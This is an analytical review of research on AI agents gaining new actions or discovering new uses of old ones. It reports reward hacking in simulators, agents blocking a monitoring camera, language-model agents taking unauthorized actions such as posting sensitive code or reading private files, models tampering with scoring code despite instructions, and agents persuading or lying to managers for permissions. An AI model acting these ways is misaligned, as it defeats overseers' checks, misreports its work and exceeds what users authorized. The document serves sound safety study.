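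Suppose the company considers two acts, answering and merging, and two consequences, harm and no harm. It believes that answering does harm with a probability of 10% and that merging never does. The two states in which merging does no harm then have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other two have zero. After the mass merge, the company decides that the chance of merging doing harm is 20%. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, the first two states lose 20 percentage points in total, falling to 72% and 8%, which keeps their ratio of nine to one. The theory does not explain how the company should arrive at the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not explain how a person arrives at their first probabilities either.

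Granting the system email access instead splits each old state into one where emailing would do harm and one where it wouldn't, and divides the old state's probability between them. If the company learns nothing else, it can keep its beliefs about answering and merging and only has to form one about emailing. A discovered use, by contrast, forces it to reconsider an action it had already approved. In practice, the company may also have to consider emailing in combination with merging, which would count as a further act in the model.

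The two theories do not match exactly. Karni and Vierø's list of acts contains whatever the decision maker believes to be feasible, which in Fermi's case did not depend on anyone's permission. The mass merge could therefore enter their model as a new act, if the company had never thought of merging unrelated tickets, or as a new link, if it counted all merging as one act. This ambiguity is the critic's objection again. If the deployer's grants define the list of acts, a discovered use always counts as a new link, and sometimes it also brings a new consequence. For example, merging might show one customer another's complaint, a harm the company had never considered. The model also assumes the decision maker believes a missing link is impossible, whereas the company had no opinion about mass merging.

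A deployer can still prepare for discoveries that it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to decision makers who expect to learn of consequences that they cannot yet imagine. In Schwarz's argument about obligation, we would not blame Maisy for failing to open the safe, even if opening it would prevent a tragedy, because she doesn't know how. The company has a similar excuse for not forbidding the mass merge, since it could have written the rule but did not know which rule to write. The excuse is weaker the second time, because the company then knows that such tricks exist and can take precautions that don't depend on the details, such as limiting how many tickets may leave the queue in an hour.

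### Credentials, persuasion and computing power

Some failures involve both kinds of growth, because the system works out how to get something its deployer had not given it. An agent that steals a password seems to have gained a new action by finding a new use for an old one. How to classify this case depends on how the agent got the password.

Suppose the company's refund system pays out to anyone who sends the right ten-digit code. The agent can already send any ten digits, so in a replay the refund goes through. By that test, refunds were always executable, and officially giving the agent the code would grant nothing new. But a missing tool makes an action impossible, while a secret, as with the safe, only makes it hard to find. The difficulty depends on the length of the code and the limits on guessing. Trying all ten billion ten-digit codes would take about 317 years at one per second,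 or 116 days at a thousand per second. If the system locks after three wrong attempts, the agent's chance of guessing the code is three in ten billion. It makes sense to treat an action as unavailable as long as that chance is negligible, and to treat issuing the code as granting a new action. A four-digit code with no limit on attempts would not make refunds unavailable, because the agent could try every code in less than three hours at one per second.

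The agent might instead find the code in an old ticket, where an employee once pasted it. This is a discovered use because the agent already had permission to read tickets, although it can now do something the company thought it had withheld. An older model with the same access might have read the code without seeing what it was for. If the company treats the incident as a permissions problem, it will change the code, and the refunds will stop until somebody pastes the new one into a ticket. But if the employee pasted the code yesterday, the agent could not have used it before then. The executable set grew because of a staff mistake, and the older model might have used the code too. Investigators therefore need to know both when the code appeared and when the company upgraded the model.

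An agent can also get a permission by asking for it. Suppose the helpdesk agent tells a manager that it needs email to ask customers for missing details, and the manager agrees. The request may be a discovered use of the agent's ability to write messages. The email permission is a new action once the manager grants it, because a person with authority could have refused and the company can reverse the decision. But a more capable agent may be better at getting the decision it wants, by arguing well or by lying. If managers approved two in ten of the old agent's requests and approve nine in ten of the new one's under the same approval rules, the agent has gained permissions because it plans better. Anyone who looked only at the list of permissions would attribute the change to the managers. To separate the two causes, a study could replace the manager with a fixed rule that no message can influence.

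Computing power is difficult to classify because the deployer can grant and withdraw it, as with a new action, but the agent can use it either to think or to act. If the agent only thinks for longer before making the same tool calls, its planning ability rises and its executable set stays the same. If it uses the extra power to send a thousand codes per second to the refund system, where before it could send only one, it has gained a new action. Sometimes the agent can find a code by thinking alone. If it has a scrambled copy of the code to check guesses against, it can try all ten billion possibilities in private, where the limit of three attempts doesn't apply. The extra computing power then counts as planning, even though the agent ends up with a credential.

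To undo most discovered uses, a deployer must restrict an old permission or go back to an older model, but it can cut thinking time with a single setting. Cutting thinking time works only if the agent has to rediscover the trick each time. If the agent keeps notes between shifts, or if the company trains the next version on records of this one's work, the mass merge will continue even with less thinking time.

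## Simulator experiments that varied actions and training separately

A company that gets a better model and new permissions on the same day can't tell which of them caused a failure. Researchers who train small agents in simulators can, because they choose the available actions, the size of the agent's neural network and the length of its training, and can change one while holding the others fixed. They can also calculate the true reward, which a company can usually only guess at. Pan and colleagues, whose simulators later researchers have reused, ran an early set of such experiments. They trained each agent from scratch on a proxy reward and then scored it on the true one. The agents were tiny compared with a language model, so the results help explain how the two kinds of growth work but provide little evidence of how often either occurs in products.

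### Nine flawed proxies in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitate human drivers. The road is either a highway with an on-ramp or a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent is a policymaker who raises, lowers or keeps the stage of social distancing rules each day. There are five stages. The agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. The glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The last simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game with eighteen possible actions in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

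Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these simulators. Some are *misweighted*, meaning they count the right things in the wrong proportions. Others are *ontological*, meaning they use a different quantity to measure the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One has the wrong *scope*, because it measures traffic only near the merge.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
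|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Counts health costs too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
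| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly, at a network size where the agent began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these *phase transitions* and stress that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller networks.

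The glucose case depends on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the patient's risk (the proxy) but raised the expected cost of treatment (the true reward). At the prices Pan and colleagues used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Many patients would still prefer the larger network's treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulator but treats cost as the flawed proxy and health risk as the true reward.

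### Network size, finer actions, training and information

Pan and colleagues group four factors under *optimization power*, an agent's "effective search space of policies". Two of them, model size and training steps, affect how well the agent plans, while a third, finer actions, expands the set of actions it can take. The fourth, better observations, fits neither description well. More COVID testing doesn't give the policymaker new actions or improve its search, but it allows rules that depend on information the agent did not have before. For a deployer, better observations resemble a permission, because somebody decides to provide the information and can stop providing it.

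The experiments varied network size in all four simulators, changing the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Overall, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The clearest example is the highway merge, where the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let the self-driving car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

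An invented case with ten cars shows why this scores well. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the nine highway cars can travel at 30, which raises the proxy, average speed, to 27, but the car on the ramp never arrives. Every agent could brake from the beginning, and a rule close to "always brake" is about as simple as a network can represent. So the agents with small networks probably could have carried out the strategy but failed to find it.

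The COVID experiment separates the two kinds of growth most cleanly. At every network size, the policymaker could only raise, lower or maintain the stage of restrictions, though these three actions still allow 3²⁰⁰ different sequences over the 200 steps of a test run. When the proxy ignored political costs, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public saw few signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues count as a political cost. Someone who disagrees might call the strategy good public health policy, since its true reward is low only because Pan and colleagues include that cost. Whether or not it was good policy, it was a newly discovered use of existing actions, because the smaller agents could have raised the stage on the same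 early days.

To test the effect of the actions themselves, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed in the traffic simulator and changed how precisely the agent could set a car's acceleration. They rounded each output to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a smaller ε gives finer control. As control became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Larger networks, by contrast, had increased the proxy reward. One possible explanation is that many strategies score nearly the same on the proxy, and finer control changes which of them training settles on. This is a guess, because Pan and colleagues describe what the cars did when the network grew but report only the rewards for the finer actions.

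Finer control can also remove actions. An agent restricted to multiples of 0.5 can choose an acceleration of 0.5, but one restricted to multiples of 0.3 can't, even though it has more actions overall. Refining the grid is certain to add actions without removing any only if each finer grid contains the coarser one, as happens when ε is halved.

They tested each remaining factor in one simulator. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. The table shows no failure for such a proxy because it covers only the effects of increasing network size. A proxy can therefore pass a test of one way to improve planning, such as a larger network, but fail a test of another, such as longer training. In the COVID simulator, testing more of the population left the proxy reward about the same and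 slightly lowered the true reward.

For the Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and they used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator keeps running. A halted plane is in no danger and doesn't need to shoot. These agents had the same eighteen actions as the others, so the exploit was a newly discovered use of old actions, although the natural repair is to fix the simulator.

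Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were bad measures of the true rewards. Across 30 runs of each trained agent, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in almost every setting, and the correlation was negative only in the merge with speed as the proxy. The correlations were stronger for agents from the first 1% of training, so a designer who checked a proxy against an agent's early behaviour would have been reassured.

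An AI system can discover a new use for an existing action without any change in its permissions, so someone has to notice the change in its behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried several simple detectors that compare an agent's choices with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. The best detector for each of five tasks ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 71% and 89% of the time. But every detector did poorly on at least one task, so a deployer would not know in advance which one to trust. One detector managed only 45% on the COVID task, where guessing at random would give 50%.

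### What changing one thing at a time leaves out

The main weakness of these experiments is that Pan and colleagues never varied the factors in combination. They changed the precision of the actions only in the traffic simulator and only at one network size, so the results don't show whether finer control would have harmed a smaller network, or whether the larger networks would have stopped the car on the ramp with coarser control.

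The effects of changing one factor at a time can't simply be added to predict the effect of changing both. In the helpdesk case, the email permission alone lowered the true reward by 9 points, and the better planner alone lowered it by 10. Together they lowered it by only 10, because the agent uses only one of its two tricks. Adding can also underestimate the harm. If a new permission is harmful only when a better planner uses it, testing each change alone will find no harm.

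Parameter counts are also an imperfect measure of planning ability, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared making a network wider with making it deeper by adding layers of calculation. In all three simulators they compared, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers beat the widest networks they tried, even though those had far more parameters. Pan and colleagues changed width and depth together, so two of their networks with similar parameter counts may have differed considerably in the strategies they could find.

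### Hide-and-seek with fixed actions

The COVID policymaker faced a simulator whose rules stayed the same. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, also kept the actions fixed but trained agents against each other. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Each agent could move, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned a reward directly for using boxes or ramps. The seekers had to stand still for the first 96 of each game's 240 steps while the hiders prepared.

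As training went on, the teams found six strategies in a fixed order, each an answer to the one before.

| Strategy | Team | Appeared after about |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | The start of training |
| Building forts from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million games |
| Using ramps to climb into the forts | Seekers | 100 million games |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | 110 million games |
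| "Surfing" to the forts on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million games |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

These counts are approximate. In a separate measurement of training speed, the standard agents took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps.

Baker and colleagues expected that stage to be the last. Box surfing was possible because the simulator's move action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is standing on the ground, and grabbing a box binds the agent to it. An agent that stands on a box, holds it and pushes itself forward therefore carries the box along. The seekers learned to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in. Both actions had been available since the first game. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the project that the researchers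 did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted chasing and fort building, but not surfing.

Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so once the hiders locked the ramps, the seekers could no longer carry one to a fort. The seekers needed roughly another 270 million games to find a way into the forts using what they had left, including the locked ramps. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues made it impossible for either team to lock ramps. The hiders instead pulled the ramp inside their room before blocking the doors. That arena also had a simpler layout, so it is not a clean test of removing the action, but the hiders did find a substitute.

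The number of games also doesn't measure how hard each strategy was to find. Surfing would have gained the seekers little while they could still carry a ramp to the fort, so training did not push them toward it until the hiders' defence made it useful. When opponents also learn, the value of each strategy can change even though the agent's available actions stay fixed.

Training also affected which strategies the agents learned. The standard setup used 64,000 pieces of experience for each update of the network. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the stage of locking ramps. Agents trained in a less varied setting, with no walls and only one agent on each team, developed just two of the six strategies. All these agents had the same three kinds of action, so an observer could not have predicted from a list of their actions which strategies would appear.

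It is less clear whether box surfing is a specification failure. The seekers did what they were rewarded for, and Baker and colleagues measured no separate true reward. They do count it among the unwanted ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulator. The clearest failure was that hiders ran out of the arena, using boxes as shields. In the final game, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area, which repairs the objective without changing the available actions. In a variant where hiders guard food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes.

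### Later work on planning with the same actions

Hide-and-seek agents improve through trial and error, so researchers can only estimate how well they plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removed this uncertainty by using a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent gets 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The designers want it to deliver one block. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a block going in, but the agent can push a block in front of the camera to block its view and then deliver a second. Under this proxy reward, blocking the camera scores about 2 points and the intended behaviour scores about 1. The true reward gives 1 point for the first block and subtracts 1 for each block after it, so blocking the camera scores about 0.

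In the main version of this test, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the exact best action for an agent that looks a chosen number of steps ahead, without training a network. They varied that number from 1 to 50 and kept the moves and rewards the same. Agents that looked only a few steps ahead generally delivered nothing, those that looked further delivered one block, and those that looked furthest blocked the camera. An agent that looked very few steps ahead could do well if it also received an overseer's accurate estimate of how useful each action would be later. When they made that estimate noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job.

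Farquhar and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent needed one, two or three blocks to obstruct the camera. The more blocks it needed, the further ahead it could look before it began to cheat. This fits the counts of possible sequences, which suggest that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead won't find a trick that takes many steps. But a deployer doesn't know the length of the shortest trick, so they recommend a conservative guess.

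Looking further ahead does not always raise the score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent follows a good strategy by luck, while the second gives it up for a path that looks better but turns bad just after the two steps it can see. So the set of strategies an agent can find needn't grow smoothly as its planning improves, even when the calculation is exact.

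Training methods can also change where the jumps occur. Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals, without a flawed proxy, and found that performance often jumped at particular network depths. A simulated humanoid fell or threw itself toward the goal with 4 layers and walked with 16. In a maze blocked by a wall, it failed with 64 layers but vaulted over the wall with 256. *Survival Reinforcement Learning (2026)* repeats some of these tasks with a different training method. On an easy task of pushing an object with a robot arm, the new method came close to the best possible result with 4 layers, while the older one needed 16. If an overseer had tied extra checks to a certain network size, a better training method could have produced the new behaviour in a network too small to trigger them.

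### Later work on the actions themselves

Fewer recent experiments change the actions. *GUI Exploration Lab (2025)*, a study of agents that navigate simulated app screens, comes closest. The agents could use actions such as "click" and "complete", and most of the reward depended on the last step, which normally had to be "complete". Early in training, one agent found a shortcut that made its outputs much shorter and quickly raised its reward, but it did not learn what to click. In response, the researchers made the actions less varied, and they report that agents then concentrated on the task. This supports the idea that an action can make a failure easier to find, though the rewards also contributed because they did not depend on most of the clicks.

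Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a cleaning robot for which one can calculate the effect of removing an action. The robot works on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of loads the robot delivers to the bin. The robot can cheat by covering dirt with a rug. It can also cheat with its ordinary vacuum by picking up dirt and never taking it to the bin, because a cell looks clean as soon as the dirt is gone.

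Osei proves that the sensor's gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of covered cells, plus one if the robot is still carrying dirt at the end. With the rug, the robot could therefore make all four cells look clean without delivering anything. Without the rug, it could make at most one cell look clean without a delivery, because it can carry only one load at a time. Removing the rug action would cut the largest possible cheat to a quarter of its size but would not eliminate it, because the robot needs its vacuum to do the job.

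Osei did not run that experiment. A robot trained on the sensor alone delivered nothing and covered two cells. Its sensor score rose from 20 to 23, so three more cells looked clean. The dirt from the third was presumably in the vacuum, although Osei's tally for this robot counts only two. A second robot, trained with a penalty for both kinds of cheating, covered nothing and made two deliveries, and by Osei's tally it finished with one load still on board. But Osei also trained that robot for longer and gave it demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed. Both robots learned a single layout.

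Other researchers have used Pan and colleagues' simulators to test remedies. In *Repairing Reward Functions*, self-driving cars again learn to block the on-ramp when average speed is the proxy, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one team's training setup. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies (2026)* adapts the same merging task. Other experiments use language models. *SimHack (2026)* changes model size and other parts of training one at a time to see when reward hacking begins, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents (2026)* trains small models in simple grid environments.

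### An experiment that would cross the two

None of these experiments varies the list of actions and the planning ability together and measures both rewards. Farquhar and colleagues came close by varying the number of blocks needed to obstruct the camera and how far ahead the agent could look, but changing the number of blocks changed how hard the camera was to obstruct and left the agent's available actions the same.

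Camera Dropbox would be an easy place to vary actions and planning separately. The designers could add a switch that turns the camera off and give some agents an action for pressing it. The experiment would need four groups: agents with and without the switch, each with a short or a long planning horizon. If the long-horizon agents cheat with or without the switch and the short-horizon agents don't, better planning is enough to cause the failure. If agents cheat whenever they have the switch, whatever their planning horizon, the new action is enough. If only the long-horizon agents with the switch cheat, the failure requires both, and a study that changed one factor at a time would have missed it.

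The same design would work in the highway merge, with every network size trained at every level of precision. Setting ε to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would make each finer set of actions contain the coarser ones. Five network sizes and ten runs of each combination would require 150 trained agents for one proxy, with the repeated runs accounting for randomness in training. Extra actions could also make a learning agent less likely to find tricks among the old ones. Camera Dropbox avoids this problem because its exact method considers every move at every step it looks ahead. Replaying each harmful strategy with its accelerations rounded to the coarser grid would show whether finer control made the failure possible or only easier to find.

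## Language-model agents tested with the same tools

Outside researchers can give several finished language models the same tools and tasks, or give one model more or less time to think. They can't retrain a commercial model at ten different sizes to see when it starts to misbehave, as Pan and colleagues did with their simulated drivers. If better planners discover more uses for their tools, then stronger models, and models that think for longer, should misuse the same tools more often. Recent tests give mixed results, partly because many of them make the bad option obvious.

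### Actions the user did not authorize

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents go beyond what a user asked of them. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done so. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and which actions fall outside the instruction. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent found the fix but also posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks.

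They ran each task with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model worked at low and high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting, and in three *harnesses* (the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results). That makes 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. In 1,315 of them (19.2%), the agent took an action on the unauthorized list. Another language model judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97.

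Rates of unauthorized action ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. These rates did not correlate with how many tasks each combination completed (r = 0.00). Agents also overstepped about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they did not (19.7%). However, 19 of the 24 combinations completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, which is too little variation for the correlation to reveal much. The tasks were also short, with limits of five minutes and 35 turns, so completing them is probably weak evidence of how well a model plans.

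Reasoning effort gives a cleaner comparison, because the model, the harness and the tools all stay the same.

| Model | Unauthorized actions at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, but it affected two models in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less in all three harnesses, and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more in all three. Both changes remain statistically significant after an adjustment for testing four models. The choice of harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol more than the effort setting did. The model overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Each harness has its own instructions and workspace tools, so the tools are identical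 only within a harness.

At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring instead of finishing, and 22% of its runs hit the turn limit. In one task, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of turns. An agent that explores this much is more likely to come across unplanned routes, but Gemini's overall rate of unauthorized actions did not rise.

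### Willingness and discovery

These results count against the idea that a model which thinks harder will overstep more. They are much weaker evidence about discovery, because of how Zhang and colleagues built the tasks. They deliberately left the unauthorized route open, so that an agent that stayed within its instructions did so by choice. Before using a task, they had GPT-4.1 Mini, a small and much older model, carry out the prescribed steps of both the permitted and the unauthorized route. A weak model could therefore carry out the unauthorized strategy once somebody described it. That does not prove it would have thought of the strategy by itself, but in many of the tasks the strategy is fairly obvious, such as posting on a forum when the agent has access to a forum account.

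Researchers call the willingness to use an ability a *propensity*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats assessing propensities as separate from assessing capabilities, and describes the science of both as at an early stage. AuthorizationBench mostly measures propensity, as does *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives an agent an acceptable tool and a harmful one, then sets up the task so that only the harmful one can complete it.

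Three other features of AuthorizationBench keep it from detecting discoveries. The original unauthorized actions are ones that some agent had already taken, so they are not new uses. The scoring counts only the actions on each task's list, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it would miss a new kind of overstepping that a better planner invented. And an agent can usually finish the task just as well without overstepping, so a system that searches for high-scoring strategies has no reason to prefer an unauthorized one. The main exception is a group of tasks in which the permitted route takes more steps than an unauthorized shortcut.

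Other evidence suggests that these agents lack restraint more than they lack understanding. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task and in 21.6% of the other runs, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In about two thirds of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it did so only after the unauthorized action.

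In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models to judge actions that somebody else proposed, and they often answered that the agent should check with the user first. All ten checked less often when they had to carry out the task themselves with tools, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This gap appears when the user's wishes are ambiguous. When three of the models were given a written policy that settled the question, they followed it in at least 97% of cases.

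An agent may also find a route and not use it. In *Invitations to Search* (2026), coding agents told to list every file on the system found hidden files but did not use them, apparently because doing so was not part of the task.

### Exploiting the scoring program

An agent has more reason to look for tricks when a program scores its work. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives models software and AI research tasks and lets them write and run code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 and other models sometimes raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code or by finding the answer it would compare theirs with. The task designers did not intend these uses of ordinary coding tools and had tried to prevent them.

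On HCAST, a set of software tasks, METR found that o3 did this in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. This may be partly because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, according to METR, which made the program easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. The difference could also come from harder tasks on RE-Bench or from the different software METR used to run the model there. Access to the scoring program resembles a permission, like the extra COVID testing in Pan and colleagues' simulator, so the difference may be due more to what the model could see than to how well it planned.

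METR also tested whether o3 understood what it was doing. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its tricks were acceptable. METR tried telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, in 20 runs each. This made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who exploited the scoring in a similar way. However, they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

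METR's impression was that o3 exploited its tests much more often than earlier models, but it had not measured the overall rates. Its checks also found five examples of such exploits in the RE-Bench runs of Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR does not say whether the older model could have used o3's tricks, so the apparent increase could come from better search, greater willingness to exploit the tests, or both.

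*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models, giving each a command line, Python and access to files. The tasks were data processing, log analysis, code optimization and reconstructing missing records. Each task could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, whereas the tasks in ImpossibleBench can be passed only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks and o3 solved 87.9%, but o3 used a shortcut in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 never did.

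Training makes a large difference to how often models take shortcuts, even when the models are closely related. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, although R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks (81.2% against 77.8%). Reinforcement learning could have made R1-Zero better at finding shortcuts or more inclined to take them, and this comparison cannot show which.

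Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the available shortcuts. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, and the median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on these versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. An exploit rate therefore depends partly on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut.

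Better planning can therefore raise or lower the rate at which a model uses exploits. It lets the model carry out more exploits, but it also makes the tasks easier to do honestly, so the model has less reason to use them. A stronger model could know more exploits than a weaker one and still use fewer, as long as the tasks stay easy for it.

Thaman's figures should be read with some caution. Each model faced ten instances of each kind of task, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7% for that kind of task. Yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3% for individual kinds of task, and its additional runs with linked tasks are too few to explain this. Small differences between models therefore mean little, although every model's rate increased on harder tasks.

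METR has since run into the same problem on a much larger scale. It estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids.

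| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The first is probably too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report, notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The third credits the model with work it did not do. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, because the model had cheated on every attempt at them. This fits Thaman's finding that shortcuts become more attractive as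 honest work gets harder.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same standard harness. This capable new model misused fixed tools more than its predecessors did, as one would expect if planning drives discovery. However, METR gives the ranking but not the rates, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rates. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

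The comparison with AuthorizationBench makes a simple link between capability and misuse hard to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions among the four models there, at 15.4%, which suggests comparative restraint with a user's accounts, but it was unusually unrestrained with METR's tests. The two rates measure different things, and a deployer who knew only one would have guessed the other wrongly.

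### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

A test score can also be misleading when an agent uses an ordinary search tool to look up the test itself. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts online. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that an improved detection process found eleven "unintended solutions" to BrowseComp questions when several agents worked together. It also found three in the single-agent setup that an earlier check had missed.

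Anthropic updated its blacklist and reran the eleven questions without the leaks. The agents still answered eight correctly, so they had not needed the leak for most of the questions. Marking the three single-agent solutions as wrong lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%, which implies that the test had about 1,250 questions.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored lower on the same benchmark, describes the same kind of correction. Anthropic again found eleven unintended solutions in the setup with several agents, but only five of those answers were still correct without the leaks. In the single-agent setup, the improved process found nine unintended solutions that the earlier process had missed, compared with three for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, the stronger model, thus shows no greater tendency to rely on leaks. However, these counts cover only the cases in Anthropic's corrections,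 so they are not full rates and can't establish which model was better at finding leaks.

It is also unclear whether such a solution is a discovered use. As with the refund code an employee pasted into a ticket, that depends on whether the leaked material was already there when earlier models took the test.

### What a test of discovery needs

To show that better planning leads models to discover new uses for existing actions, a study needs a route that raises the score and that weaker models fail to find with the same tools. Replaying the stronger model's actions can show that the weaker model could have taken the route. It is harder to rule out that the weaker model found the route and declined to take it. To check this, the tester can describe the route to both models and see which of them use it.

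Suppose a weak model takes the route in 2 of 100 runs and a strong model takes it in 30. If the weak model takes it in 35 runs when given a description of the route, it already had the tendency to take the route but rarely found it unaided. If the weak model still takes it in only 2, the strong model either has a greater tendency to take the route or is better at carrying it out. The description has to be neutral, since a model could interpret it as permission or as a warning.

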